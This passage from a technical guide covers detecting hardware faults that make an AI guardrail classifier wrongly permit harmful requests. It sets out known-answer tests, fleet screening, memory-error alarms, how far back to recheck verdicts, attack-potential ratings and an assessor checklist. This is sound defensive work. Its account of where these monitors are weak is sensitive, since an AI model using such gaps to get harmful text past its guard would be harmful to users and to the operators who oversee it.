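| Knowledge of the target | Were public documents enough, or did the testers need confidential designs? |
| Access | Did they need an account, one robot or a whole batch of robots? |
| Equipment | Did they use an ordinary computer or a specialised laboratory? |

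Evaluators give points for each factor, and more points mean a harder attack. They score finding the attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). Scoring them separately matters because an attack that took experts months to develop may be easy to repeat once somebody publishes the code. A team that has attacked one delivery robot might need very little effort to attack the next.

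Under GlobalPlatform (2026), evaluators give no rating to a product whose easiest known attack has a total score of 15 or less. A total of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with basic capabilities. The level rises to enhanced-basic capabilities for 21 to 24 and moderate capabilities for 25 to 30.

These points were meant for smartcards, so applying them to a data-centre GPU takes some judgement, but the questions are useful even without a score. An assessor should ask for the easiest attack that worked, who tried, how long they spent and what they did not attempt. The assessor should also date the answer, because a GPU that seemed safe from Rowhammer before *GPUThor* might get a lower rating now.

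### Known-answer tests in service

Once the guard is in service, the operator can send it known-answer tests among the real requests. If a fault spoils a share f of verdicts, the chance that n independent tests reveal it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a fault that spoils 2% of verdicts, 150 tests give 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

Suppose a guard gives 20 verdicts a second and the operator adds one test for every 100 real requests, or one every five seconds:

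| Verdicts the fault spoils | Tests for 95% detection | Time | Real verdicts spoiled by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 seconds | 250 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 minutes | 290 |
| 2% | 149 | 12 minutes | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.2 hours | About 300 |

The last column barely changes, because a fault that spoils fewer verdicts also takes longer to find. The number of spoiled verdicts depends mainly on the proportion of tests, and doubling that proportion halves the number. If one request in 100 is harmful and the fault affects all requests equally, about three of the 300 spoiled verdicts would be for harmful requests that the guardrail failed to block.

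The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Sending the same input 150 times to a chip with a stuck bit may give the right verdict every time. The operator should send many different inputs, of the lengths and types that the guard normally receives, to every accelerator that runs it. Most should be harmful, to reveal missed blocks, with some harmless ones to reveal false blocks.

Caching can also cause a test to miss faults, because the serving engine may reuse stored results and skip most of the calculation. The operator should turn caching off for some tests, to check the arithmetic, and leave it on for others, to check the cached data.

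If the guard returns a score, the operator should compare it with the score from healthy hardware, using the tolerance described earlier for comparing two copies. This can reveal a fault that shifts many scores before any verdict changes. Some tests should also run through the enforcement point, with a test account as the recipient, because the text could still be delivered after the guard correctly returns "block".

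Known-answer tests are too slow to stop an immediate danger. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that, under ISO 26262, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the time from the fault to the accident. If a robot could hit someone 0.4 seconds after a fault and needs 0.25 seconds to stop, the protection has less than 0.15 seconds to detect the fault. The rule checker and expiring permissions can react that fast, while known-answer tests find the damaged module before it produces another dangerous plan.

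### Screening the fleet and withdrawing chips

Large operators screen their machines by taking them out of service for thorough tests or by running short tests alongside their normal work. Meta has described doing both with its servers. Thorough tests can cover more of the chip, but short tests can run much more often and under realistic conditions.

The chatbot company has 13 guard servers and some spares. Each night it could replace one guard server with a spare and test the removed server until morning, which would cover all 13 in about two weeks. A server that developed a new defect would then run for about six and a half days on average before its next thorough test. Because the company controls the batches during this test, it can use a fixed set of inputs and require results that match those of a healthy server bit for bit, which is a much stricter check than comparing verdicts in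 service.

The test should keep the chip as busy as normal work does, because one of the faulty machines Ma and colleagues studied made far fewer errors when it paused between steps.

Memory-error counters can provide an additional alarm. Suppose a healthy GPU corrects an average of one memory error every ten days. If errors occur independently, an alarm set at three or more errors on one GPU in a day would go off by chance about once in 6,500 GPU-days. With 104 GPUs in its 13 guard servers, the company would get a false alarm roughly every two months, which would take little effort to investigate. Real errors tend to cluster, so the company should adjust the limit to its own records and compare each GPU with others of the same type. A single uncorrectable error should always raise an alarm.

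An error count of zero is reassuring only if ECC is on and the counter works. The monitoring software should therefore check both, along with the IOMMU setting, and raise an alarm if a report is missing.

A server that fails a test should stop checking real requests immediately. Engineers can then test it under load, reload its weights and look for a loose connection or overheating. If it fails again, they should replace the accelerator. Moving the faulty accelerator to the generator would not solve the problem, because the same defect could weaken the generator's refusals.

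Passing another 150 tests isn't enough to clear a suspect chip. If engineers think there is an even chance that it has a defect affecting 2% of verdicts, 150 passes still leave about a 5% chance that it is defective. It takes 342 passes to reduce this to 0.1%, the share of machines in its fleet that Meta reported as defective. Intermittent faults may need days of tests at different temperatures and loads.

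Automatic withdrawal needs a limit, because a mistake in the test could otherwise shut down every server. If several servers fail the same test just after a software update, the update is the more likely cause. The operator should switch to the second guard while engineers investigate, rather than ignore the alarms to keep the service running.

### After a detection

Before resetting the accelerator, engineers should save its error logs and, if possible, the damaged data, because a reset may erase both. Comparing the damaged weights with a clean copy shows which bits changed. One isolated flip suggests a natural fault, but if several bits flipped near memory that another program was using, engineers should open a security investigation.

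The operator then has to decide which past verdicts to recheck, which depends on the test that found the fault:

| What revealed the fault | How far back to recheck |
|---|---|
| A changed weight hash | To the last successful hash |
| A wrong known-answer test | At least to the start of the last 150 tests that the server passed, or further if the fault seems to affect fewer than 2% of verdicts |
| Thorough screening | To the last thorough test that the server passed |
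| An uncorrectable memory error | To the last successful check of the affected data, or to the last restart if there was none |

One successful known-answer test is a poor starting point, because a single test misses a fault that spoils 2% of verdicts 98% of the time. Going back 150 tests covers about 12 minutes and 15,000 verdicts in the earlier example. A server last tested thoroughly 13 days ago would have produced about 22 million verdicts since then.

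When there are many verdicts to recheck, the operator should start with "permit" verdicts in the most dangerous categories, because the system has already sent that text, and then check verdicts with scores near the threshold. Wrong "block" verdicts can wait unless they stopped something urgent.

The recheck should use the same weights and software on another host whose accelerator has recently passed screening. If the operator suspects a flaw in the chip's design, that host should have a different type of chip. If the flaw may affect a whole batch, the chip should come from another batch. The operator should allow for normal variation between healthy chips before attributing a changed verdict to a fault.

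Other work on the same accelerator may also need attention, including replies from a generator that shared it, cached blocks that other requests used, and any guard the operator fine-tuned there.

The operator can recheck only if it still has the prompts and replies. Keeping them for two weeks would cover the interval between thorough tests but would also create a store of private conversations. An operator that can't justify storing them should screen the servers more often.

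For each detection, the operator should record:

- the time, the test, and the expected and actual results
- the accelerator's serial number, host and position in the server
- the versions of the driver, built-in software, serving engine and guard
- the temperature, clock speed, power limits, and ECC and IOMMU settings
- the memory-error counts and weight hashes before and after the event
- the verdicts rechecked, the number that changed and any harm that followed
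- who withdrew the accelerator, and who approved its return and on what evidence

These records also improve the next fault-injection campaign. Yu and colleagues recommend using reports of real failures to choose which faults to inject, because they found gaps between the failures that tools simulate and those that occur in practice.

### Checklist for an outside assessor

| Question | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
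|---|---|---|
| What did the fault-injection campaign test? | A written property that includes the enforcement point | Results that give only the model's accuracy |
| Which faults did it cover? | A fault list that matches the threat model | Only single flips in weights |
| How realistic were the faults? | Results from at least two levels | Protection that engineers tested with only the fastest tool |
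| How often did the guard miss a block? | Missed blocks, harmful inputs, number of different faults and the upper limit | A percentage of all runs |
| Do the checks work when they are faulty themselves? | Results with a second fault in the check | No such test |
| How hard is a deliberate attack? | The easiest successful attack, rated by the five factors, with a date | Random injection as the only evidence |
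| Would the operator notice a failing chip? | The proportion of known-answer tests and the variety of their inputs | A few fixed inputs that the guard has never failed |
| How does the operator screen the hardware? | Dates, test loads and a list of withdrawn chips | Tests that run only on idle machines |
| Are the memory protections on? | Current ECC and IOMMU settings from every guard server | No errors on any card, and nobody who has checked the settings |
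| Can the operator recheck old verdicts? | The record of a real or rehearsed detection | Logs that expire before the next thorough test |
| Does the whole system fail closed? | A demonstration with a fault that the assessor chooses | A demonstration that stops at the guard's verdict |
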